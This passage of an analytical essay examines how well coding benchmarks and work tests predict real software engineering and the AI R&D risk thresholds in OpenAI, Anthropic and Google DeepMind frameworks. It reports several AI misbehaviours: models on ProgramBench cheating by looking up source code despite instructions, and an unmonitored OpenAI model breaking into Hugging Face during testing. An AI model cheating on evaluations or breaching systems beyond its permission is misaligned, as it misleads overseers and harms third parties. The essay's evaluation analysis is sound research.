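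How high a model scores also depends on how much the benchmark's makers demand. Cognition reports scores for eight models on both version 1.1 and version 2.0. The two rankings correlate at 0.83, but Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's original one, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding small problems in the originals. Some changes that real projects accepted would therefore probably lose points on version 2.0. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people judge such tools.

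### Paid freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to measuring whole jobs. AI agents get the same instructions and files as freelancers whom clients had paid to do the projects. An agent succeeds on a project if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

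Four models in Anthropic's table have scores on both this index and FrontierCode 2.0.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 17.9% |

The four models rank in the same order in both columns, though four is too few to conclude much from that. The gaps between models differ greatly from one column to the other. Opus 5.5 is less than four points behind Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode but finishes only about half as many of the index's freelance projects.

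As a measure of software engineering, the index is contaminated because many of its projects are in fields such as design, video and architecture. A model that improves at drawing floor plans gets a higher score without becoming a better programmer. The index is also deficient because it leaves out jobs that require discussion with the client, such as the invoice complaint. Even so, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is strong evidence that agents have become much better at finishing real work, because evaluators compare each result with one that a client paid for.

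### Work inside AI companies

AI developers can also look at the work models do inside their own companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

The estimate covers the kind of real work that risk thresholds refer to, but it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. If those models tend to overrate Claude's part in a project, collecting more of their ratings won't correct the error. Claude could also lead a piece of work without doing it well. And the share of work it leads could rise because it runs many small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, even if people still do all the work they used to do.

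Surveying staff also has problems. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on an employee survey, which METR (2026) considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the wording was flawed and people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) said that AI tools had made them three times as fast (the median answer) and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For March 2025, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, but a METR experiment around that time found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. The survey and the experiment covered different groups and used different measures, but the contrast is a reason to distrust self-reported productivity.

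An experiment can avoid the employer's selection problem, but it has become harder to run. METR pays developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they choose, and they must do about half of these without AI. By February 2026, according to METR (2026), between 30% and 50% of the participants were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and other developers were unwilling to take part. This selection excludes many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR regards its estimate of how much AI helps as a likely lower bound.

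METR has also examined research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main conclusion that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate is based on an index that Epoch AI calculates from benchmark scores. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the other evidence.

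### Benchmarks that predict benchmarks

Most published predictions of real-world ability forecast a score on another benchmark, including those in NVIDIA's comparison of ten models, *PACE* and Zhu's analysis. None of these studies recorded whether the models did well at jobs that someone needed done. The armed services had the same limitation when they checked a written test against training grades rather than performance on the job.

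A correlation between contest scores and SWE-bench scores can be too low or too high. Broken tasks and luck add noise, which hides part of any real relationship. But contest problems and SWE-bench tasks are both graded with hidden tests, and this shared format pushes the correlation up.

The second effect can be large. Suppose that half of the variance in contest scores comes from contest skill and half from a knack for satisfying hidden tests. Half of the variance in the engineering benchmark comes from engineering skill and half from the same knack. If contest skill and engineering skill correlate at 0.30, and the knack is unrelated to both, the two scores correlate at

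0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65.

The contest score's correlation with engineering skill itself is only √0.5 × 0.30, or about 0.21. A researcher who saw only the 0.65 correlation would wrongly think the contest is a good predictor, and correcting that correlation for unreliability would push it even higher.

Agents may also improve fastest at the work that is easiest to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete, and added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful. A measure of success that included only work a program can grade would have missed this weakness.

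A better criterion is possible with the methods that already exist. Researchers could take models released at about the same time, give each one ordinary run at jobs that arose after its training, and have several maintainers judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Extra judges are worth the cost. If one judge has a reliability of 0.52, the average of three has a reliability of

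(3 × 0.52) / (1 + 2 × 0.52) = 0.76,

and a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.44 instead of 0.36. The researchers could then check months later which changes were still in use and which ones somebody had had to repair.

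## Which task features improve prediction

Most AI developers won't pay several maintainers to judge whole jobs for every new model, so they need cheaper tests that predict what the maintainers would decide. They can make a contest-style task more like real work by lengthening it, setting it in an existing program or leaving part of the request vague. Each change costs money, and a more realistic test doesn't always predict better.

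### Realism in hiring tests

Psychologists call a test's resemblance to the job its fidelity. In 1974, James Asher and James Sciarrino reviewed studies of work samples and proposed that the more elements a test shares with the job, the better it predicts job performance. Their proposal applies Thorndike and Woodworth's idea about training to testing.

Later data gave modest support to using work samples to predict job performance. In 2005, Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland combined 54 samples with 10,469 people and found an average correlation of 0.26 between work samples and job performance, or 0.33 after correcting for unreliable measures of performance. Much cheaper simulations of a job can predict performance about as well. In 1990, Stephan Motowidlo and colleagues gave managers written descriptions of awkward situations at work and had them choose a response. The managers'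 scores correlated at 0.28 to 0.37 with supervisors' ratings.

Making tests more realistic can still improve prediction. In 2011, Filip Lievens and Fiona Patterson followed 196 doctors who had taken a knowledge test, a written test about situations at work, and a set of live exercises. All three predicted how well the doctors later did their jobs, and the live exercises improved on the predictions from each written test.

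Employers can match a test to a job by content, having candidates do the job's own tasks, or by constructs, using tasks that draw on the same abilities even if they look different. Sackett and colleagues' ranking of hiring methods favours content, while Hough and Oswald argue for constructs. The ten models in NVIDIA's comparison are a small test of these views. Yu and colleagues gave the base models APTBench, the question set made from records of agents at work. Its questions about online research predicted the finished models' ranking on SWE-bench Verified as well as its software questions did, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.88. Its questions about where in a program to fix a bug had a correlation of only 0.38, although that task is very close to what SWE-bench requires.

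The evidence favours explaining prediction by the abilities a test measures, though many of the software questions had faulty answers. It also means that adding code to a test is not enough to improve prediction. Task features help when they draw on abilities that an agent needs and contests don't measure.

### Length

METR has studied task length more than anyone. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. They assembled 170 tasks, from picking out a file in a few seconds to software projects of many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. The more than 800 attempts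 took 2,529 hours in total.

The researchers then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. For a task of length t, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t)),

where h is the model's 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the Rasch model, with human time in place of a difficulty estimated from the models' own results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, which makes the odds of success roughly h to t. On an eight-hour task the odds were therefore 59 to 480, an 11% chance.

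The time humans took to complete a task strongly predicted how difficult it was for models. The logarithm of that time had a correlation of −0.91 with the models' average success rate, meaning that models succeeded less often on longer tasks. By comparison, the success rates of two models across tasks had an average correlation of only 0.73.

The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for models better at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a linear relationship. Between 2 and 30 minutes, human time hardly affected difficulty. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Replacing 3-minute tasks with 20-minute ones may raise a benchmark's cost but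 add little information.

Very long tasks help because they keep strong models from scoring near the maximum, but they are scarce. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That was soon too few. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for many of the long tasks were guessed, not measured. Choices in the analysis also matter more when models score near the maximum. METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction had little effect on the horizons of older models but lowered those of recent ones by up to 20%.

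Errors in the human completion times mostly affect the size of time horizons rather than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

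In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America reports that time horizons on METR's original plot double every four months and that growth has remained exponential on tasks with checkable answers. The main obstacle to adding even longer tasks is measuring how long people take to do them. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, and with horizons doubling every four months, models would catch up within months.

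### Contests that last two weeks

ALE-Bench helps separate the effect of task length from the other differences between contests and software jobs. The Japanese company Sakana AI introduced it with AtCoder in 2025. It contains 40 problems from AtCoder's heuristic contests, such as planning delivery routes or factory schedules. Nobody knows the perfect answer to these problems, so the grader scores a program by how good its answers are. Some of the contests last four hours and others about two weeks. Dębiak beat OpenAI's entry in a heuristic contest in 2025.

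ALE-Bench has long tasks, many rounds of feedback and a high score ceiling. In other ways it is still a contest, with complete instructions, an empty file to start from and no maintenance afterwards.

Ordinary contest problems may predict engineering poorly because they are short, or because they lack a codebase and come with complete instructions. If length is the cause, ALE-Bench, which uses longer contests, should predict engineering much better than LiveCodeBench does for the same models. It should do little better if the cause is the missing codebase and complete instructions. Nobody appears to have published that comparison. In METR's November results, models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, which hints that length is not the main problem.

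### An existing codebase

A test can include an existing codebase without the expense of running an agent. RepoBench requires only a short completion, yet it was the best predictor among the short benchmarks in NVIDIA's study, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.46 for LiveCodeBench.

RepoBench's advantage over contest problems is uncertain. Yu and colleagues don't report how strongly RepoBench and LiveCodeBench scores correlate with each other, but if the correlation is 0.50, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight with only ten models, even if the two benchmarks were equally good predictors. The advantage is also much smaller on Terminal-Bench, at 0.51 against 0.38, so tasks that require reading a project may mainly predict success at changing one.

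People work much faster in a codebase they know. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A benchmark that times tasks with outsiders will therefore overstate how useful a model is to an experienced team. This affects the estimate for every model, but it need not change how the models rank.

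### Vague and messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues also checked their longer tasks for 16 "messy" features, such as a novel situation, a resource that can run out, or a need for real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of these and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. For each additional feature, models' success rate was about 8% lower than the task's length would predict.

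Messiness did not change how fast models improved. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from the beginning of 2023 in both the messier and cleaner halves. Clean tasks therefore seem adequate for tracking progress, at least up to moderate messiness, but estimates based on them of how often a model will succeed at a messy job will be too high.

Evidence from inside AI companies supports this. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons others had extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

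Some of that gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. If OpenAI used the times of staff who knew the code, the difference between maintainers' and contractors' times could account for a factor of 5 to 18, which would leave a gap of roughly 2 to 7 times. Naam's comparison also starts from extrapolated horizons instead of measured ones.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) isolates one kind of vagueness, in which much of the required behaviour is undocumented. It gives an agent a finished program and its user documentation, but none of its code, and asks the agent to write a program that behaves identically, in any programming language. To find the undocumented behaviour, the agent must run the original and work out which inputs to try. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, and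 the median program has 8,635 lines of code.

None of the nine models tested in May 2026 fully rebuilt a single program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. A full rebuild must pass every test, and the median task has 770. A program with an independent 99.5% chance of passing each test would pass all 770 only 2% of the time. Real failures cluster, which makes a perfect score somewhat more likely, but because all nine models scored zero, this measure can't predict which of them will do better on real-world software work. Running all 200 tasks cost about $760 with Opus 4.7 and $5,400 with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took five times as many steps.

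MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, also has agents rebuild programs without seeing the source code, but gives them some of the tests. In its first results, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, which Epoch AI guessed would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. The same model completed no tasks on ProgramBench. The visible tests may be one reason, since they give the agent specific failures to fix, but the two benchmarks also used different programs and computing budgets.

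Neither benchmark is vague in the way the invoice complaint is, because a model can always find out what the software should do by testing the original program. A customer may not know what they want, or may want something the law forbids. No published result shows whether models that are good at working out requirements from a program are also good at working them out with a customer.

### A test at the decisive step

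Contestants find out within seconds whether a program works and can then try again, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, each of which depends on the ones before. Kwa and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how they handle such long sequences. In 12 of 31 sampled failed runs, the older GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1 did so in only 2 of its 32 failed runs, though it gave up too early in half of the 32.

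Most base models can't operate an agent's tools, so Yu and colleagues start them partway through a job that a stronger agent has already done.

They first record an agent as it completes a task. Then they replay the recording and run the task's tests after changes to the code, until they find the first step at which the tests pass. They call this the decisive step. The base model sees everything that happened before it, and they test the model in three ways:

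| Test | What it measures | SWE-bench Verified | Approximate 95% interval | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How probable the model finds the action that worked | 0.964 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.833 |
| Multiple choice | Whether it can pick that action out of four | 0.867 | 0.52 to 0.97 | 0.796 |
| Continuation | Whether any of 32 attempts to go on from there passes the tests | 0.951 | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.930 |

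The correlations are Spearman's, for the same ten models as before, and the intervals again use Fisher's approximation. All three tests correlated more strongly with SWE-bench Verified than RepoBench did, though their intervals overlap RepoBench's, which runs from 0.42 to 0.96. Only the likelihood test's interval lies entirely above LiveCodeBench's, and the gap is very small.

For the likelihood test, Yu and colleagues measure the successful action's surprisal in bits per byte of text. A text to which the model assigns probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits. On one set of tasks, the base versions of Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron-3-Nano scored 0.092 and 0.149, respectively. At those rates, a 1,000-byte action would have a surprisal of 92 bits under Qwen and 149 under Nemotron, so Qwen would assign it 2⁵⁷ times the probability. The score takes little compute because the model doesn't have to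 generate any text.

Most of the predictive power comes from showing the model real work in progress, since averaging the likelihood over every step of the recording already gives a correlation of 0.915. Using only the decisive step raises the correlation to 0.964 by correcting the order of two pairs of models.

These results are the best published evidence that a particular feature improves prediction, but they probably overstate how well the method works. Yu and colleagues built the three tests from DeepSWE, whose tasks resemble those in SWE-bench Verified: both require changes to existing software and use automatic tests to check them. The two static tests, likelihood and multiple choice, were worse at predicting results on Terminal-Bench, which involves more varied work. However, the tests didn't have to come from the same benchmark they were used to predict. When the researchers built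 them from SWE-bench Verified itself, the correlations were 0.915, 0.903 and 0.906, and two of the three were lower than with DeepSWE.

They also tried several variants on the same ten models. The multiple-choice test reached only 0.665 when they scored each answer separately instead of showing all four together. A method adjusted until it ranks ten models correctly will usually do worse on the next ten, so they would need to repeat the experiment with models they haven't used before.

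### Grading more than the tests

Making a task longer or messier doesn't improve prediction if the grader doesn't check the part that makes it harder. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), Hua, Na and colleagues read the test code for 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work. In 13 of them, a solution could contain wrong data and still pass every test. One task asks an agent to upload a file of user records to a storage service. Six tests check that the program runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the records with the originals. One additional check caught three deliberately faulty programs that had passed all six.

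Lax grading of this kind is easy to fix, but judging whether code is clear or a design is sensible usually takes a person, as in the maintainers' reviews of changes that had already passed the tests, and people disagree. If someone judging a model's work were as unreliable as a supervisor rating an employee, with a reliability of 0.52, the noise would multiply the test's correlation with job success by √0.52, or 0.72. An automatic test with a reliability of 0.95 would lose almost none of its correlation. The judged test would therefore need a true correlation of 0.81 to predict as well as an automatic test with a true correlation of 0.60. Using several judges per task would reduce the noise but multiply the cost of grading.

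Human grading can detect progress that pass/fail scoring misses. If only useful evaluations count, every model scores zero at designing them. Newsroom America reports that, on a finer scale, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

Stricter grading lowers scores, but its effect on the ranking of models is less clear. If maintainers reject half of every model's passing changes, the ranking stays the same. Human grading improves the ranking only if some models write much sloppier code than others with the same pass rate.

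### Unpublished tasks

Models can sometimes recall the published fixes for SWE-bench Verified, and an agent with internet access can look up an answer. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access on *ProgramBench* but told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, 20% to 21% of those by two other strong models, and 1% of those by the much weaker GPT-5 mini. Most of the cheating flagged in the three stronger models was looking up the original source code. Cheating that varies this much between models can change their ranking as well as raise their scores. Filtering out cheaters afterwards is unreliable, because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models. The benchmark's standard version blocks internet access.

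A model can still use what it memorized in training when its internet access is blocked. To test for this, Yang and colleagues had the models write each program in a different language from the original. Scores fell for both Claude Opus models but rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models. Memorization may have helped some models, but it doesn't explain the results as a whole.

METR keeps most of its task material private for this reason, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of many of the tasks are public. Few tasks fall in some ranges of length, and many of those are cybersecurity contests, so a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for errors, and OpenAI found many errors in public benchmarks by reading the problems.

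Using unpublished tasks keeps training on the test from inflating scores, but it doesn't make the test more like real software work. Nemotron-Cascade 2 beat Qwen3.5 on contest problems and lost to it on agent tasks, and using unpublished problems would not have changed that.

### What a contest score adds to a better test

A developer that already runs a repository-level test might still want a contest score as well, since it costs so little. Psychologists judge such an addition by its incremental validity, the improvement in prediction when one test joins another. If two tests correlate with the criterion at r₁ and r₂ and with each other at r₁₂, the best weighted combination of them has a correlation R with the criterion, where

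R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

Take a repository test with a validity of 0.83 and a contest with 0.46, about the values for RepoBench and LiveCodeBench, and suppose that the two correlate at 0.50. Then

R² = (0.689 + 0.212 − 0.382) / 0.75 = 0.692,

and R is 0.83. Adding the contest score has improved the prediction by 0.002. Its own validity of 0.46 is almost exactly what one would expect if it predicted engineering only through what it shares with the repository test, which would give 0.83 × 0.50 = 0.42.

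Ten models are too few to detect such a gain. Adding a column of random numbers would raise R from 0.83 to about 0.85 on average, because the fitted weights always capture some noise.

The result depends on the correlation between the two benchmarks, which nobody has published. If it were 0.20, adding the contest score would raise R to 0.88. If it were 0.80, R would be 0.90, but the contest score would get a negative weight, so of two models with equal repository scores, the one with the lower contest score would be predicted to do better on the job. This can happen when both tests reward algorithmic skill but the job requires little of it, because the contest score then helps to subtract that skill from the repository score. It would be rash to rely on such a pattern without data from far more than ten models.

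The formula also shows why a new benchmark can be worth building even when it is a mediocre predictor alone, provided it measures something existing tests leave out. For example, suppose a test of how well a model clarifies vague requests had a validity of 0.46, no better than the contest, but correlated at only 0.10 with the repository test. Adding it would raise R from 0.83 to 0.91.

### How strong the evidence is

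The next table ranks the six features by the evidence that they help to put models in the right order for real software work.

| Feature | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback over many steps | Tests built from agents' recorded work correlate at 0.87 to 0.96 with SWE-bench Verified | Ten models, and tasks much like the criterion |
| Existing codebase | RepoBench correlates at 0.83, LiveCodeBench at 0.46 | The gap could be chance and is small on Terminal-Bench |
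| Length | Human time tracks what models find difficult, and long tasks avoid ceilings | Little effect between 2 and 30 minutes |
| Unpublished material | Some models look up or remember far more answers than others | New contest problems can still rank agents wrongly |
| Grading beyond tests | Wrong or unusable work often passes | Stricter grading may lower all scores alike |
| Incomplete specification | Models succeed less often at messy tasks | Progress looks the same on clean ones |

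The order of these features would be different for someone who wants to know how often a model will finish a job. Grading and incomplete specification would come first, because lax tests and complete instructions can make every model look more capable than it is without changing their ranking.

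## Using test scores to judge risk thresholds

An AI developer with a published risk threshold has to decide whether a model has reached it, so the model's level of ability matters more than its rank among other models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that defines thresholds and describes how the company will respond when a model reaches them. The thresholds closest to autonomous software work are those for AI research, which exist because models that speed up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner.

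### What the frameworks say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version, considers High a reasonable first threshold because models below it aren't frightening in this respect.

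Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

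Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or that Anthropic expects it to, and that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

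Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. Yearly gains multiply, so if the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress.

At the threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and public risk reports with outside review. It also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, including security against the best-resourced states, but does not commit to adopting them on its own. The first version of the policy went further by committing Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

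Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for machine learning research, the points at which a model's research ability could, if poorly managed, make society less able to manage AI risks. Google DeepMind can keep developing a model that has reached such a level if it protects the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) well enough. Before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways, the company must also judge the remaining risk of severe harm acceptable.

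The frameworks give developers a lot of discretion over which evaluations count. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which ones will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" and expert judgement, and to judge research ability it may also use evidence of how much its models speed up its own work.

Anthropic has already declared its threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 amendment to the company's share prospectus, which bases the decision on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, had stated with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because the system card covers a single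 model, while the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research.

### Interview questions as safety evidence

In 2024, OpenAI used contest-like questions to help judge how dangerous a model was. Its framework then had a category called model autonomy, which covered concerns such as a model acquiring resources by itself to become more capable. The tests in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) included questions from the company's interviews for research engineers. OpenAI warned in the card that success on short questions does not necessarily carry over to long projects.

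The interview questions also gave the model help that an engineer wouldn't have, because OpenAI counted the tests as part of the information the model received. In the card's section on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI explains that it judged models on a single attempt, without showing them the tests, because a real engineer has to change a program without knowing the tests in advance.

An employer who hires based on interview questions can watch a new engineer for months before handing over anything important, but people making a safety decision about a model have no such trial period. The warning in the card therefore leaves them little reason to treat a high score as evidence of autonomy.

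The next year, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rated that model Medium for autonomy, citing its better coding and research engineering. OpenAI could still release it because the company's rules allowed deployment of any model whose risk was rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place.

### What developers use now

Anthropic's recent system cards rely on broader evidence than test scores alone. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from automated research as low because the model is well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and because it speeds up their work about as much as the existing trend would suggest.

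METR (2026) also assessed that model before its release, drawing mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI research ability. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. In one, called Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report.

Another of METR's tests, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It has a clear goal and a numerical score, like an olympiad problem, but the contestant does a piece of real AI research, as a job applicant does real work in a work-sample test.

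METR (2026) concluded, mainly from a strong speedrun result and information from Anthropic, that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The broader evidence is harder to check than a test score. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out its earlier threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's report that month did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. OpenAI had even less outside scrutiny on self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the GPT-5.5 system card named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity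 and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement.

### From a correlation to a level

A generous assumption is that contest scores predict AI research ability as well as LiveCodeBench predicted SWE-bench Verified results in NVIDIA's study, where the correlation was 0.46. The typical forecast error would then be √(1 − 0.46²), or 0.89 standard deviations of ability, which is only 11% smaller than without the contest score.

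A model that scores two standard deviations above average on the contest does better than about 98% of models. With a correlation of 0.46, its expected research ability is 0.46 × 2 = 0.92 standard deviations above average. If the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above average, the model's expected ability is 0.58 below it. Dividing that gap by the typical error gives 0.65, which on the normal curve means a 26% chance that the model is past the threshold. If the test's correlation were 0.83, the same score would mean a 61% chance. At 0.95 the chance would be 90%, so one such model in ten would still fall short.

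The example also assumes that researchers know where the threshold lies on the scale. To locate it, they would have to measure both contest skill and research ability in models on both sides. Developers report that models so far have mostly been on one side, so any forecast of a crossing has to extrapolate beyond the data.

Even researchers who tried to measure the criterion itself could not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed its threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration of the company's progress below the threshold factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by July 15, although, according to Zinner, most of the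 researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A contest score would have been almost no help in determining whether the factor was 1.9 or 2.1.

### Cut-offs and two kinds of error

A developer that uses a test to make decisions has to choose a cut-off score at which it will act. It can then miss a model that is past the risk threshold or raise a false alarm about one that isn't. A lower cut-off leads to fewer misses but more false alarms.

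The next table shows the trade-off for 1,000 imaginary models, of which 100 are past the threshold. Scores and ability follow a joint normal distribution. The correlation with ability is 0.46 for the contest and 0.83 for the better test. The 0.83 figure is RepoBench's correlation in NVIDIA's study.

| Models the developer acts on | Contest: missed | Contest: false alarms | Better test: missed | Better test: false alarms |
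|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 70 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Top 20% | 52 | 152 | 17 | 117 |
| Top 50% | 19 | 419 | 1 | 401 |
| Top 80% | 3 | 703 | 0 | 700 |

A developer who acts on the models with the top 10% of contest scores misses 70 of the 100 dangerous ones. Choosing the same number of models at random would miss 90. To miss only 3, the developer has to act on 800 models, 703 of them harmless. With the better test, the developer misses 17 when acting on only 200.

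The right cut-off depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is C times as bad, and a model has a chance p of being past the threshold, the expected harm is C × p from leaving the model alone and 1 − p from acting. Acting has the lower expected harm when p is greater than 1/(1 + C). If a miss is 19 times as bad, the developer should act whenever p exceeds 5%. A model with an average contest score in the table has a 7% chance of being past the threshold, so the developer should act on it, and on about 65% of all the models.

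A recent cybersecurity case at OpenAI shows both the risk of underestimating a model and the expense of precautions. Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to their computing costs. It also paused training for about two weeks. A false alarm over a harmless model would bring the same expense and delay unnecessarily.

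The table also depends on the base rate, the share of all models that are past the threshold. If it were 1% instead of 10%, acting on the top 10% of contest scores would catch about 5 of the 10 models past the threshold, and 95 of the 100 alarms would be false. If it were 50%, a model in the bottom half on the contest would still have a 35% chance of being past the threshold. An evaluator can't tell from contest scores alone which base rate applies.

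Nobody has a long enough record of past models to calculate the base rate at which new ones pass a risk threshold, so developers have to estimate it from trends, and the estimate changes as models improve. For example, Anthropic's determination in November implies that it now thinks some of its coming models have a high chance of passing. A test-score cut-off that made sense a year ago, when few people expected a model to pass the threshold, would now miss too many models that do.

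One remedy is to act shortly before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the company's next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. If the model is still far away, the company can move the alert threshold. Setting such a margin requires forecasting how fast ability will grow, which has been difficult. Anthropic's first policy required a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company admitted in 2024 that its methods couldn't make such predictions confidently and that it had relied on rough estimates.

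### Ruling a capability out

A developer might conclude from a low contest score that a model can't do autonomous research. This inference is sound only if the research requires contest skill and the score reflects the best the model can do.

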